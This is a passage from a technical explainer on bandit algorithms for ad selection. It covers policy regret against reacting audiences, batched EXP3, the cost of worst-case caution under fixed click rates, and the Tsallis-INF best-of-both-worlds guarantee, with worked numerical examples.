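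The same work also shows that the conflict disappears if the other side is itself a learner with low ordinary regret and its behavior changes little when the last few moves change. Low ordinary regret then implies low policy regret. EXP3 is stable in this sense. The result may apply to a rival advertiser who adjusts bids with a similar algorithm. It gives no assurance about wear-out, because a person who is bored with an ad isn't trying to minimize regret.

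### Why no guarantee covers every reaction

No algorithm can keep policy regret sublinear against every adaptive adversary, even when the benchmark contains only policies that show a single ad throughout. The proof by Arora and colleagues uses an audience whose response depends only on the first ad it sees. Any algorithm must show some ad first, so there is an ad $y$ that it shows first with probability $p > 0$. The first page view has a loss of 0. Every later page view has a loss of 1 if the first ad was $y$ and 0 otherwise, regardless of what the site shows later.

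The algorithm's expected loss is $p(T-1)$. Always showing some other ad would have incurred no loss, so policy regret grows linearly with $T$. With ten ads, the algorithm shows at least one of them first with probability 1/10 or more, so its expected loss over a million page views can be about 100,000 or more. Ordinary regret is zero throughout, because all ads have the same loss at any given page view.

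Exploring doesn't help, since the mistake happens before the algorithm has any data and no later choice can undo it. Real audiences seldom make an early mistake so permanent, but the theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every audience, so any positive result has to restrict how the audience can react.

EXP3 has a weakness of its own that doesn't depend on the first choice. Suppose each ad's loss always equals EXP3's current probability of showing it. Arora and colleagues state that the probabilities then converge to equal shares, so with ten ads EXP3 keeps losing about 0.1 per page view. If the site instead showed one ad all the time, the probability EXP3 computes for that ad would fall, and so would its loss, so the total loss would grow sublinearly with the number of page views. This resembles an extreme form of wear-in, in which repeating any one ad lowers its loss but EXP3 keeps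 switching between ads.

### Showing each ad in batches

Arora and colleagues first consider bounded memory, a restriction under which the loss at a page view depends only on the present choice and the $m$ choices before it. They handle this case by making EXP3 change ads less often. The site divides the campaign into batches of $\tau$ page views. EXP3 draws one ad per batch, the site shows it throughout, and EXP3 then receives only the average loss over the batch.

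Showing the same ad for a whole batch of page views helps with ads that need repetition. Suppose ad C gets 6% if it also ran at the last three page views and 1% otherwise, while ad D always gets 2%. If the site mostly shows D, C usually gets 1% when plain EXP3 tries it, so D is the better choice at those page views. EXP3 can therefore settle on D with no ordinary regret, although always showing C would earn three times as much. In a batch of 18 page views, C gets 1% on the first three and 6% on the other 15. Its average is about 5.2%, so C now scores higher than D.

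The batches also close the gap between the two kinds of regret. After the first $m$ page views of a batch, the audience remembers only the current ad, so people respond exactly as if the site had always shown it. The comparison with "always $y$" can therefore be wrong only at the start of each batch, by at most $m$. There are about $T/\tau$ batches, and each counts as one round for the underlying algorithm. If its ordinary regret after $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$, then for $\tau > m$ the policy regret is at most

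$$\tau\,R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau$$

The last term covers an incomplete final batch. Longer batches reduce the middle term but leave EXP3 fewer rounds in which to learn. For their version of EXP3, Arora and colleagues use the bound $R(J) = \sqrt{7JK\ln K}$, and with $\tau = (7K\ln K)^{-1/3}\,T^{1/3}$ the leading term of the policy regret bound is

$$(m+1)(7K\ln K)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

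This is sublinear, so the average loss per page view approaches that of the best single ad. The algorithm doesn't need to know $m$, as long as the batches are longer than the memory.

For ten ads, a million page views and a memory of five, the batch size is about 18, which gives EXP3 about 55,600 rounds. EXP3's regret contributes about 54,000 clicks to the bound and the starts of the batches add about 278,000, for a total of roughly 332,000, almost a third of the page views. An ad with a 5% click rate would earn only 50,000 clicks, so an algorithm that got no clicks would still satisfy the bound. The leading term drops below 5% of page views only after about 280 million page views, and below 1%, the difference between click rates of 5% and 4%, only after about 35 billion.

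A site that knows $m$ can do better with a batch size of about 85, for which the same formula gives 176,000. Arora and colleagues also suggest ignoring the first $m$ page views in each batch when calculating its average loss. EXP3 then gets data only from people who have adjusted to the current ad, and its regret guarantee has to hold only against oblivious adversaries.

However, $m = 5$ is a favorable assumption. For the 10,000 people who take turns visiting and each remember one ad, $m$ was 10,000, and batches of 18 are far too short for the theorem to apply. Even with the best batch size for that memory, the bound falls below 5% of page views only after about 87 billion views. Running a separate copy of EXP3 for each visitor would reduce $m$ to the number of ads that person remembers, but it would also reduce $T$ to the number of pages that person opens. For ten ads and 100 page views,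 even the bound on ordinary regret is 68.

A benchmark that can switch ads would in principle count the gain from rotation. Arora and colleagues allow for this by running EXP3.S, a version of EXP3 designed for such benchmarks, in the same batches. But the bound, which is already too large, then grows by a factor of roughly the cube root of the number of switches, ignoring logarithmic terms.

In 2012 it was unclear whether any algorithm could improve on $T^{2/3}$. Dekel and colleagues proved in 2014 that none can in the bandit setting, even if the audience's only reaction is to add a fixed loss for each switch. *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (Feng and Loh, 2018) obtains the same growth rate, up to logarithms, when losses depend on the current and previous choices and the algorithm sees every option's loss after each round. In its construction,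 each round's loss is a hidden loss from the previous choice, plus 1 for switching. Seeing the losses of all the current options therefore reveals nothing about the hidden loss of an option the algorithm didn't choose.

Their lower bound for two arms is $T^{2/3}/(500\log_2 T)$, which is only about 1 for a million rounds. The results establish how regret must grow in the worst case, but not whether a good algorithm would lose a handful of clicks or a hundred thousand in a campaign of that size. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for MTS with Bandit Access to Multiple Predictors* (2025) derives a policy regret bound for the same setting without batches, using a method that keeps the current arm until the underlying probabilities change.

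### Fatigue that never fades

No memory bound shorter than the campaign can account for permanent fatigue. In the two-ad example, A's click rate depends on whether it has already had its 1,000 good showings, however long ago that was. Suppose the site has shown only B for the last $m$ page views. A's click rate on its next showing is 6% if it has never run, but 2% if it ran 1,000 times before the site switched to B. The last $m$ choices are the same in both cases, so they can't determine the loss. Setting $m$ to the length of the campaign doesn't help, because a batch would then have to be longer than the campaign.

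For this kind of fatigue, though, plain EXP3 limits policy regret against single ads. Suppose an ad's click rate depends only on how often people have seen that ad, and never rises with repetition. Then at each page view, ad A's click rate would be at least as high after the actual history as after a history of showing only A. The benchmark for ordinary regret is therefore at least as high as the one for policy regret, as in all four rows of the table. So EXP3's bound of $\sqrt{2KT\ln K}$ also applies to policy regret, without batches or any limit on memory, and it still holds if click rates also vary with the season.

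This argument fails when repetition improves an ad, as it does for C, or when one ad lowers the response to another. Even where it holds, the benchmark is too low. A site whose ads wear out gains most by moving from one to the next, and a guarantee of 80 clicks minus a margin is not much help when 100 are available. For a campaign as short as the example, the margin is about 75 clicks, so the algorithm guarantees only about 5.

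### Limiting the size of the reaction

Another option is to restrict how strongly people react instead of how long they remember. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) does this in its analysis of an algorithm called COMPASS-Hedge. It assumes that an option's expected loss at time $t$ differs by at most $\varepsilon_t$ between any two histories, and that these limits add up to at most a constant times $\sqrt{n}$ over any $n$ consecutive rounds. Losses may depend on the entire history, but the total effect of that dependence must be small.

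Under a limit like this, ordinary regret is close to policy regret. Replacing the actual history with "always $y$" changes the benchmark by at most $\varepsilon_t$ in round $t$, so the two kinds of regret differ by at most the sum of the $\varepsilon_t$. If the constant is 1, this sum is at most 1,000 over a million page views. With ten ads, EXP3 would then have a policy regret of at most about 7,800 clicks, compared with 332,000 for the batches under bounded memory.

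Lasting fatigue far exceeds this limit. Past showings can change A's click rate by four percentage points at every page view from the 1,001st onwards, which adds up to about 40,000 over a million page views, or 40 times the limit. Hu and colleagues extend their analysis to reactions that add up to order $T^\gamma$ for any $\gamma$ below 1, with a correspondingly weaker bound, but this still excludes a lasting change, which adds up to order $T$. The condition suits audiences whose reactions are tiny or die out over the campaign. With a constant of 1 and a million page views, the limit allows an average change of 0.1 percentage points per page view.

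COMPASS-Hedge needs full information, meaning it must see the loss of every option after each round, so it can't be used to choose ads. One of the experiments uses daily returns of S&P 500 stocks, where an investor can look up the returns of stocks they didn't buy, but a website can't look up whether a visitor would have clicked on a different ad. The theorem bounds ordinary pseudo-regret, so bounding policy regret requires the extra step above. COMPASS-Hedge is also guaranteed to stay within order $\log^2 T$ of a chosen safe baseline. Hu and colleagues note that this kind of guarantee is much harder to achieve with bandit feedback, where constant regret against one fixed arm forces linear worst-case regret against others.

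### Audiences that follow a fixed rule

Under the bounded-memory assumption, the audience's responses can change arbitrarily from one page view to the next, as long as they depend only on recent choices. If the way people react stays the same throughout the campaign, an algorithm can learn it by pooling all the data.

Recent work studies this idea in Markov games, where each episode has several steps and both players' moves affect what happens next. In advertising, an episode might be one person's visit to a site, and the site would choose a policy for the visit, such as "show A on the first five pages, then B". The benchmark is the best fixed policy, so unlike a benchmark of single ads, it can include rotation within a visit. The audience may also react to the policies of earlier episodes, for instance by expecting worse ads after a run of bad ones.

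In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) show that the impossibility result also holds in Markov games: policy regret is linear in the worst case if the opponent remembers everything. Another difficulty is that the number of episodes an algorithm needs can grow exponentially with episode length if the opponent's behavior may change arbitrarily over time, even when the opponent has no memory. If the opponent has bounded memory, follows a fixed reaction rule and responds similarly to similar policies, an algorithm can achieve policy regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ now counts episodes.

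*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends this rate to games in which the learner sees only part of the situation, as when a website sees customers' clicks but not their moods. The algorithm fits models of the environment and the opponent to all the data so far. Among the models that fit well, it picks the one whose best policy has the highest predicted reward, and it follows that policy for an epoch. The maximum length of an epoch doubles each time, so a million episodes need only about 22 scheduled epochs, compared with 55,600 batches in the earlier example. At the start of each epoch, the algorithm discards $m-1$ episodes while the opponent adjusts to the new policy. It ends the epoch early if later data contradict the model, because otherwise one over-optimistic choice could run for a large part of the campaign.

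A matching lower bound shows that $\sqrt{T}$ is the best possible rate. The $T^{2/3}$ results still hold, because their constructions let the losses change over time, while here the reaction rule stays the same. A change of season could break that assumption, as could an audience whose response jumps when the policy changes slightly. Arora also extends the analysis to memory that never ends but fades geometrically, which is closer to how people forget an ad than a sharp cutoff is. For bounded memory, the algorithm needs to know $m$, and in either case it needs a family of models that includes the true one.

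## What does the caution cost when customers do not react?

If every ad has a fixed click rate, a worst-case algorithm still finds the best ad but takes longer, because it guards against changes that never happen. Zimmert (2020), in *Adversarially robust stochastic multi-armed bandits*, describes the drawback of algorithms like EXP3 as "significantly slower learning". The number of clicks lost depends mainly on how much the ads differ, how noisy the clicks are and how long the campaign runs.

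### Small steps and noisy estimates

Suppose a site runs ten ads for a million page views, one with a click rate of 6% and nine with 5%. The learning rate that gives EXP3 its best bound is then about 0.00068. Ignoring random variation, the best ad's estimated total loss after $t$ page views is $0.01t$ lower than each other ad's, so EXP3 shows each weaker ad $\exp(-0.00068 \times 0.01t)$ times as often as the best one. The best ad therefore gets half of the traffic only after about 324,000 page views, almost a third of the campaign.

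EXP3 loses about 3,390 clicks in this way. If the gap were ten times as large, the best ad would have half the traffic after 32,400 page views, but each showing of a weaker ad would lose ten times as many clicks. The total loss would still be about 3,390, which is $\ln K/\eta$, the first term of EXP3's regret bound. An algorithm that relies on fixed click rates benefits more from a large gap, because it needs far less data to detect one.

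A higher learning rate would speed EXP3 up but also make it overreact to noise in its estimates. Consider an ad with a click rate of 5% that EXP3 shows with probability 1%. Its estimated loss is 100 on 0.95% of page views and zero on the rest. These estimates are correct on average, but their standard error falls to one percentage point only after about 940,000 page views. An ordinary average of the ad's clicks reaches the same precision after 475 showings, or about 47,500 page views. EXP3's estimate is noisier because it also varies with how often the ad is shown.

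EXP3 needs this kind of estimate because an ordinary average can mislead when click rates change and the ads ran at different times. But some of the noise is avoidable. In *Tsallis-INF*, Zimmert and Seldin also use an estimate that subtracts 1/2 from the loss before dividing by the probability, then adds the 1/2 back. For the ad in this example, that removes about three quarters of the variance.

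### How often to test an ad that looks worse

An algorithm that has probably found the best ad still has to test the others now and then. According to Zimmert and Seldin, when click rates are fixed, it should show a weaker ad at page view $t$ with probability about $1/(\Delta^2 t)$. Over $T$ page views, this adds up to about $\ln T/\Delta^2$ showings, because $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/T$ is roughly $\ln T$. Testing more often wastes clicks, and testing less often leaves too high a risk that the algorithm has settled on the wrong ad.

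A worst-case algorithm can't rely on old results, because an ad that used to be poor may have improved. It therefore tests rejected ads with a probability of about $1/\sqrt{t}$, which adds up to about $2\sqrt{T}$ showings. Every algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ in the worst case, so this much testing doesn't make the algorithm's regret guarantee grow at a faster rate.

Forced testing can lose few clicks. EXP3++, a variant of EXP3 that adds forced testing, shows each ad for this purpose with probability at most $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\ln K/(Kt)}$ on page view $t$, according to *An Improved Parametrization and Analysis of the EXP3++ Algorithm* (2017). With ten ads, that allows each ad at most about 480 extra showings in a million page views, or about 4,300 for the nine weaker ads together. If their click rates are 0.01 below the best ad's, those showings lose about 43 clicks, far fewer than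 EXP3 loses through its slow start.

Noisy estimates are another reason to test more often. If an algorithm shows a weaker ad with probability $1/(\Delta^2 t)$ and nearly every showing has a loss of 1, the difference between the estimated total losses averages $\Delta t$, with a standard deviation of about $0.7\Delta t$. Both grow in proportion to $t$, so the comparison never becomes more reliable. With a probability of $1/\sqrt{t}$, the standard deviation is about $0.8\,t^{3/4}$. The average difference exceeds this after about 4,400 page views if the gap $\Delta$ is 0.1, but only after about 44 million if it is 0.01. Earlier algorithms added exploration to deal with this noise, but the proof for Tsallis-INF does not need accurate estimates of the gaps.

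Ignoring constants, the rate $1/\sqrt{t}$ is the higher of the two only after $t = 1/\Delta^4$, which is 10,000 page views for a gap of 0.1 and 100 million for a gap of 0.01. The familiar contrast between $\sqrt{T}$ and $\log T$ describes the long run, so when gaps are small it may not apply until after the campaign has ended.

### Ten ads and a million page views

The simplest version of Tsallis-INF has a worst-case bound of about $4\sqrt{KT}$, or 12,650 clicks for ten ads and a million page views. With the less noisy estimates, the bound is about 7,720. EXP3's bound is 6,790 if the campaign's length is known in advance. Otherwise, it is $2\sqrt{KT\ln K}$, as *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) reports, or about 9,600.

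These bounds don't depend on the ads' click rates, but the Lai–Robbins rate does. In the table, one ad has the highest click rate and the other nine share a lower one.

| Click rates (best ad, others) | Lost clicks at the Lai–Robbins rate | Showings of weaker ads at that rate | Lost clicks if the site picks ads at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 40% | 620 | 6,200 | 90,000 |
| 50%, 49% | 6,200 | 620,000 | 9,000 |
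| 6%, 5% | 1,330 | 133,000 | 9,000 |

The bound of 12,650 is about 20 times the Lai–Robbins figure in the first row, twice the figure in the second and 9.5 times the figure in the third. These ratios are only a rough guide to scale. The bound is an upper limit, and the algorithm's actual loss may be much lower. The Lai–Robbins figures come from a theorem about ever longer campaigns, so the loss in a campaign of a million page views could be lower than they are. With a gap of 0.01, the bound is higher than the 9,000 clicks that a site would lose by picking ads at random, so it guarantees nothing useful.

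The last two rows have the same gap, but the Lai–Robbins figure is much lower for click rates of 6% and 5%, because rare clicks vary less. Thompson sampling can exploit this, but UCB1 can't. UCB1 keeps returning to a weaker ad until its bonus has shrunk to about the size of the gap, which takes roughly $2\ln T/\Delta^2$ showings. For a gap of 0.1, that is 2,760 showings per weaker ad, or about 2,500 lost clicks in total. For a gap of 0.01, it is 276,000 showings per weaker ad, so the nine weaker ads would need about 2.5 million showings, more than the million page views available. Leaving luck aside, UCB1 then loses about 6,700 clicks. EXP3 loses 3,390 plus whatever its noisy estimates add, which is at most another 3,390 under its bound. Relying on fixed click rates therefore doesn't clearly make UCB1 lose fewer clicks than EXP3 in this campaign.

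When the ads are nearly equal, a cautious algorithm may lose no more clicks than one that learns faster. With click rates of 6% and 5.9%, a site that showed a weaker ad on every page view would lose only 1,000 clicks, and one that chose ads at random would lose 900. The Lai–Robbins formula gives a loss of about 14,000, which is impossible in so short a campaign. No algorithm has time to learn much, so learning faster helps little.

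A longer campaign widens the difference in clicks but shrinks it as a share of the total. At 100 million page views, the worst-case bound rises from 12,650 to 126,500 clicks, while the Lai–Robbins figure for click rates of 6% and 5% rises only from 1,330 to 1,770. But the worst-case bound falls from 21% of the best ad's clicks to 2%.

The bound can also depend on how often the best arm fails. *Achieving Minimax-Optimal First-Order and Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret* (Zhang, 2026) gives an algorithm with worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{KL^*}$, where $L^*$ is the best arm's expected total loss. If a site chooses among ten servers and the best one fails on 1% of requests, $\sqrt{KL^*}$ is a tenth of $\sqrt{KT}$. For banner ads the two are almost the same. Even an ad with a 6% click rate has a loss on 94% of page views, so $\sqrt{KL^*}$ is only 3% smaller than $\sqrt{KT}$.

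### Experiments with fixed rewards

Zimmert and Seldin ran the most direct comparison. One arm had an average reward of $(1+\Delta)/2$ and all the others $(1-\Delta)/2$. As in their experiment with shifting rewards, they varied the gap $\Delta$ and the number of arms, and they used the same number of runs and rounds. Thompson sampling had the lowest regret. Tsallis-INF was a close second with the less noisy estimates and third with the ordinary ones. UCB1, EXP3 and EXP3++ had much higher regret, with no large differences among them.

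UCB1 did no better than EXP3, which fits the rough calculation for ten ads. Tsallis-INF came a close second, but that result may not carry over to banner ads, because all the average rewards in this experiment were close to one half. Rare clicks give Thompson sampling an advantage that the experiment didn't test.

Zimmert and Seldin also tested BROAD, another algorithm meant to do well on both stable and changing data, but its regret was so high that they ruled it out for practical use. Zimmert concludes that the earlier algorithms of this kind did not beat the worst-case baseline over realistic campaign lengths, even though their regret on stable data eventually grows much more slowly. In another experiment, all the arms were equally good except for one weaker arm, and Tsallis-INF's regret fell as the number of good arms increased.

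EXP3 did better in an earlier experiment with just two arms, whose average rewards were 0.5 and 0.6. *PAC-Bayes-Bernstein Inequality for Martingales and its Application to Multiarmed Bandits* (Seldin, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2011) compared it with UCB1 in 1,000 runs of 10,000 rounds and 100 runs of ten million rounds. EXP3's regret was about the same as UCB1's or lower for the first two million rounds, and higher after that.

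Seldin and colleagues explain that EXP3 chose the weaker arm about $\sqrt{t}$ times and UCB1 about $\ln t/\Delta^2$ times. At two million rounds, these counts are 1,414 and 1,451. At ten million they are about 3,160 and 1,610, so EXP3 would have lost around 155 more rewards than UCB1, out of the six million that the better arm yields. EXP3's worst-case bound for that many rounds is about 5,270 lost rewards, so it lost far fewer on these data than the bound suggests. A version of Exp3.P did so badly that they left it out of the graphs for the longer runs.

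Seldin, Szepesvári and colleagues (2013) reported further experiments and a sharper analysis of EXP3 on stable data in *Evaluation and Analysis of the Performance of the EXP3 Algorithm*. They also modified EXP3 so that its regret on such data is logarithmic. Much of the extra regret therefore seems to come from particular design choices in EXP3, and a site can avoid some of it without giving up robustness.

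*NCCL-BOT* (Shteingart, Sapio and colleagues, 2026) tested a bandit algorithm on measured data from a different field. NVIDIA's library for passing data between graphics processors has to choose a method for each transfer, and it normally uses a fixed formula. The researchers replayed recorded timings for 154 kinds of transfer, with 100 choices for each. The formula was already right for 79% of them. On those, a version of UCB1 that started from the formula's predictions lost time to exploration, but the median loss was only 0.98% of the transfer time. Over all 154 kinds, UCB1 lost 1.6% on average and the formula lost 6.1%. When the researchers simulated a change that turned the best method into the worst, the formula lost 45% and UCB1 lost 6.6%.

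Exploration lost little here partly because Shteingart and colleagues had tuned UCB1's bonus to less than a tenth of its usual size. The methods also differed greatly, since choosing at random lost 47%. Ads with click rates of 5% and 6% are much harder to tell apart. The researchers also tried EXP3 and Tsallis-INF, but the three best learners in tuning were UCB1, a refinement of it called KL-UCB, and Softmax, which favors options with better average results.

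### What the caution buys

In the campaign with click rates of 6% and 5%, an algorithm that matches the Lai–Robbins rate shows weaker ads on 133,000 of the million page views. EXP3, if it loses between 3,390 and 6,790 clicks, shows them on between 339,000 and 679,000. Its caution therefore puts weaker ads on about 206,000 to 546,000 more page views and loses 2,060 to 5,460 more clicks, which is 3% to 9% of the 60,000 clicks that the best ad alone would have earned.

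Now suppose that click rates change so that a stochastic algorithm shows a weaker ad throughout, one percentage point below the best. The site then loses 10,000 clicks, while EXP3's bound limits the loss to 6,790. If we treat that bound as EXP3's actual loss with or without such a failure, choosing EXP3 lowers the expected loss only if the chance of failure is above about 63%. With click rates of 50% and 40%, the site would lose 100,000 clicks in a failure, and a chance above about 6% would be enough. The case for EXP3 is therefore much stronger when the ads' click rates differ a lot.

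A change in click rates doesn't always cause such a failure. *Explore no more* (2015) tested variants of EXP3 with ten arms over a million rounds. One arm had an average reward of 0.6 throughout, while another started at 0.4 and jumped to 0.9 halfway. An algorithm that stayed with the early leader would finish 50,000 rewards behind one that always played the improving arm. UCB1, which the study didn't include, would probably switch, because it would have tried the improving arm about 600 times in the first half, and after the jump almost every new result would raise that arm's score. The study found that one variant of EXP3 was much more robust to the change than plain EXP3. This variant adds a small constant to the probability in its estimates, which keeps them from becoming extremely large.

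EXP3's caution gives little protection against wear-out, however. In the earlier example, where ad A drops from 6% to 2% and ad B stays at 4%, suppose A's drop comes after 500,000 showings. Over a million page views, a site that switches to B as soon as A drops gets 50,000 clicks, and one that never switches gets 40,000. Ignoring random variation, EXP3 gets about 41,100, because it adds up losses from the start of the campaign and A's good results outweigh its bad ones until the end. EXP3 still satisfies its regret bound, even though switching too late loses the site almost 9,000 clicks.

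## Can one algorithm do well whether or not customers react?

A site rarely knows in advance whether its click rates will change. An algorithm that assumes fixed rates can lose clicks for the rest of the campaign if they change, while EXP3 learns slowly for little benefit if they don't. A best-of-both-worlds algorithm guarantees regret of order $\log T$, or close to it, when click rates are fixed and of order $\sqrt{T}$ when they vary arbitrarily, without needing the site to specify which case holds. These guarantees are for ordinary regret against the best single ad, not for policy regret.

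### Starting from fixed click rates

Bubeck and Slivkins (2012), in *The best of both worlds*, gave the first such algorithm. It assumes fixed click rates until the data contradict them. With two ads, it works as follows:

1. Show each ad half of the time until one is clearly ahead. Call the length of this phase $\tau$.
2. From then on, show the leader at most page views and the other ad with probability $\tau/(2t)$ at page view $t$.
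3. After every page view, check whether the data still look like fixed click rates. If they don't, switch to Exp3.P for the rest of the campaign.

If the first phase lasts 10,000 page views, the trailing ad gets 5% of the traffic at page view 100,000 and 0.5% at page view one million. Showing it this rarely loses little reward and still provides some data for the checks.

The main check compares two averages for each ad. The plain average divides clicks by showings. The weighted average estimates the ad's click rate over all page views by dividing each click by the probability with which the algorithm showed the ad, as EXP3 does with losses. If the rate is fixed, the two averages differ only by chance. Suppose instead that the trailing ad's rate is 4% for the first 10,000 page views and 8% for the next 90,000. Its weighted average is then about 7.6%, but its plain average is only 6.8%, because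 5,000 of its roughly 16,500 showings came before the change. A second check tests whether the leading ad's advantage stays close to what it was at the end of the first phase.

These checks need very wide margins, or random variation would trigger them. The first phase ends only when the two estimates differ by $24C/\sqrt{t}$, where $C$ is of order $\log T$. If we set $C = \ln T$ for a campaign of a million page views, detecting a gap of 0.1 would take about 11 million page views. Bubeck and Slivkins call the algorithm a proof of concept.

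Its regret under fixed click rates grows like $\log^2 T$. Auer and Chiang (2016), in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*, reduced this to $\log T$, with pseudo-regret of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$ in the worst case. To keep regret as low as $\log T$, an algorithm must show a rejected ad so rarely that any single test of it often gives a false alarm. Their algorithm therefore waits for on the order of $\log T$ alarms before switching to Exp3.P. If ten independent tests each had a one in four chance of a false alarm, all ten would give one only about once in a million times. Waiting for this many alarms loses clicks when the change is real, but few enough to keep the worst-case bound.

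The permanent switch is a drawback when the audience reacts, because even a harmless reaction can trigger it. If people tire of all ads equally, a rejected ad's plain average, which comes mostly from early showings, ends up above its weighted average. A large enough difference makes the site switch permanently to Exp3.P, even though the best ad has not changed. Both algorithms also require the campaign's length in advance.

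### Starting from arbitrary losses

The alternative is to take a worst-case algorithm and lower its regret on stable data. Seldin and Slivkins did this in 2014 with EXP3++, which uses forced tests to estimate the gaps. Its regret on stable data grew like $\log^3 T$, and Seldin and Lugosi reduced this to $\log^2 T$ in 2017. The powers matter in practice because, for a million page views, $\ln T$ is 13.8 but $\ln^2 T$ is 191.

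Tsallis-INF achieves $\log T$ without forced tests, estimated gaps or a known campaign length. Like EXP3, it keeps an estimated total loss $\tilde L_a$ for each ad and updates it in the same way. At page view $t$ it then picks the probabilities $w_a$ that minimize

$$\sum_a w_a \tilde L_a - \frac{4}{\eta_t}\sum_a \sqrt{w_a}$$

where $\eta_t$ is the step size. The first sum alone would put all the traffic on the ad with the lowest estimated loss. The second sum, the regularizer, favors spreading the traffic, because the square roots add up to 1 if one ad gets everything and to $\sqrt{K}$ if all $K$ ads get equal shares. It is a form of Tsallis entropy, which gives the algorithm half of its name. (INF stands for "implicitly normalized forecaster".) EXP3 comes from the same kind of formula with ordinary entropy in place of the square roots.

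The solution is

$$w_a = \frac{4}{\eta_t^2\,(\tilde L_a - x)^2}$$

where $x$ is the number, below all the estimated totals, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. There is no closed formula for $x$ in general, but Newton's method finds it in a few iterations. With the step size $\eta_t = 2/\sqrt{t}$ that Zimmert and Seldin use, the formula simplifies to $w_a = t/(\tilde L_a - x)^2$.

Suppose that at page view 100 the estimated total losses are 90 for ad A and 100 for ad B. Then $x$ is about 78.7, so the algorithm shows A with probability $100/11.3^2$, or 78%, and B with probability $100/21.3^2$, or 22%. The table lists the possible results.

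| What happens at page view 100 | A's new total | B's new total | A's probability at page view 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visitor clicks on either ad | 90 | 100 | 77.9% |
| A runs and gets no click | 91.3 | 100 | 75.5% |
| B runs and gets no click | 90 | 104.5 | 84.5% |

The square in the formula leads to the right amount of testing in the long run. If click rates are fixed and B's gap is $\Delta$, B's estimated total loss exceeds A's by about $\Delta t$. B's probability is then roughly $t/(\Delta t)^2 = 1/(\Delta^2 t)$, which is the ideal rate of testing in this case, and the algorithm reaches it without being given $\Delta$. According to Zimmert and Seldin, a power other than the square root would require a regularizer tuned to the gaps.

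For any losses, including losses that depend on past choices, they prove that the pseudo-regret is at most

$$4\sqrt{KT} + 1$$

If click rates are fixed and one ad is strictly best, it is also at most

$$\sum_{a \neq a^*} \frac{4\ln T + 12}{\Delta_a} + 4\ln T + \frac{1}{\Delta_{\min}} + \sqrt{K} + 8$$

where $a^*$ is the best ad and $\Delta_{\min}$ the smallest gap. For ten ads, with nine of them 0.1 below the best, the second bound is about 6,130 clicks in a million page views and 7,810 in a hundred million, against 12,650 and 126,500 for the first. With a gap of 0.01, the logarithmic bound becomes the lower of the two only after about 34 million page views, so for most pairs of similar banner ads it adds nothing to the general one.

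The less noisy loss estimates described earlier improve the constants. With these estimates and click rates near one half, the leading term of the logarithmic bound is within a factor of two of the Lai–Robbins lower bound.

### Why the regret limits itself

The proof of the logarithmic bound uses the regret itself to limit the regret, without having to show that the loss estimates are accurate. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Proof for Tsallis-INF without Fenchel Conjugates* (Lee and Orabona, 2025) gives a version that fits on a few pages. Let $w_{a,t}$ be the probability that the algorithm shows ad $a$ at page view $t$.

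The first step holds for any losses. The usual analysis of such algorithms gives

$$\bar R_T \le \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{a\neq a^*} c\,\sqrt{\frac{w_{a,t}}{t}}$$

for a constant $c$. The right-hand side depends only on how much traffic the weaker ads get. In the worst case they share it equally throughout, and the sum comes to at most $2c\sqrt{(K-1)T}$. That already proves a bound of order $\sqrt{KT}$.

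The second step uses the fixed gaps. Each showing of a weaker ad loses $\Delta_a$ on average, so the regret is also exactly

$$\bar R_T = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{a\neq a^*} \Delta_a\, w_{a,t}$$

Now write $\bar R_T$ as $2\bar R_T - \bar R_T$, and use the inequality for the doubled part and the equation for the part we subtract:

$$\bar R_T \le \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{a\neq a^*}\left(2c\sqrt{\frac{w_{a,t}}{t}} - \Delta_a w_{a,t}\right)$$

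The bracket is at most $c^2/(\Delta_a t)$ for any probability $w_{a,t}$. Summing this bound over the campaign gives at most $c^2(1+\ln T)/\Delta_a$ for each weaker ad.

The bracket stays small however much traffic the weaker ad gets. For example, with $c=1$, a gap of 0.1 and page view 10,000, the bracket is largest when the weaker ad gets 1% of the traffic, where it equals $0.002 - 0.001 = 0.001$. It falls to about 0.0002 if the ad gets 0.01% of the traffic, and to $0.02 - 0.1 = -0.08$ if the ad gets all of it. The worst case for $\sqrt{T}$ regret requires the weaker ads to get a lot of traffic for a long time, which with fixed gaps would imply more regret than the first inequality allows.

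The constant in this proof is $c=16$, so the bounds are $32\sqrt{(K-1)T}$ and $256\sum_a (1+\ln T)/\Delta_a$. For ten ads and a million page views, the first bound is 96,000 clicks, compared with 12,650 in the original. Lee and Orabona chose a shorter proof over better constants, so their version is the better one to read for the proof, but the original's bounds are the ones to use.

### When two ads tie for best

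The sums in the proof must leave out the best ad, because its gap is zero and it therefore has no negative term to offset its square-root term. If two ads tie for best, the proof can leave out only one, and nothing offsets the other's square-root term. Zimmert and Seldin therefore assumed a single best ad. They suspected that the algorithm didn't need this assumption, because ties did no harm in their experiments.

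Ito proved them right in 2021 by showing that the logarithmic bound holds for the same algorithm even when ads tie for best, as Jin, Liu and Luo report in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023). Ito's bound has an extra term $D$ for any differences between the tied ads during the run, which is zero when click rates are fixed. Jin and colleagues then removed the assumption of a single best ad for a broad family of regularizers, including ordinary entropy, by using step sizes that differ from ad to ad. They also made other powers of Tsallis entropy work without knowledge of the gaps, which the original analysis could not do.

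Ties affect their bounds, though. The usual measure of difficulty is the sum of $1/\Delta_a$ over the weaker ads, and their version adds $1/\Delta_{\min}$ for each ad tied for best. With five tied ads and five others 0.1 below them, the measure is 100 instead of 50. These are only upper bounds, so ties don't necessarily raise the regret itself.

### Which reactions the logarithmic bound covers

The proof would still work if the equation in its second step were an inequality with some slack. Zimmert and Seldin therefore state their theorem for any environment in which

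$$\bar R_T \ge \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_a \Delta_a\,\Pr(a_t = a) - C$$

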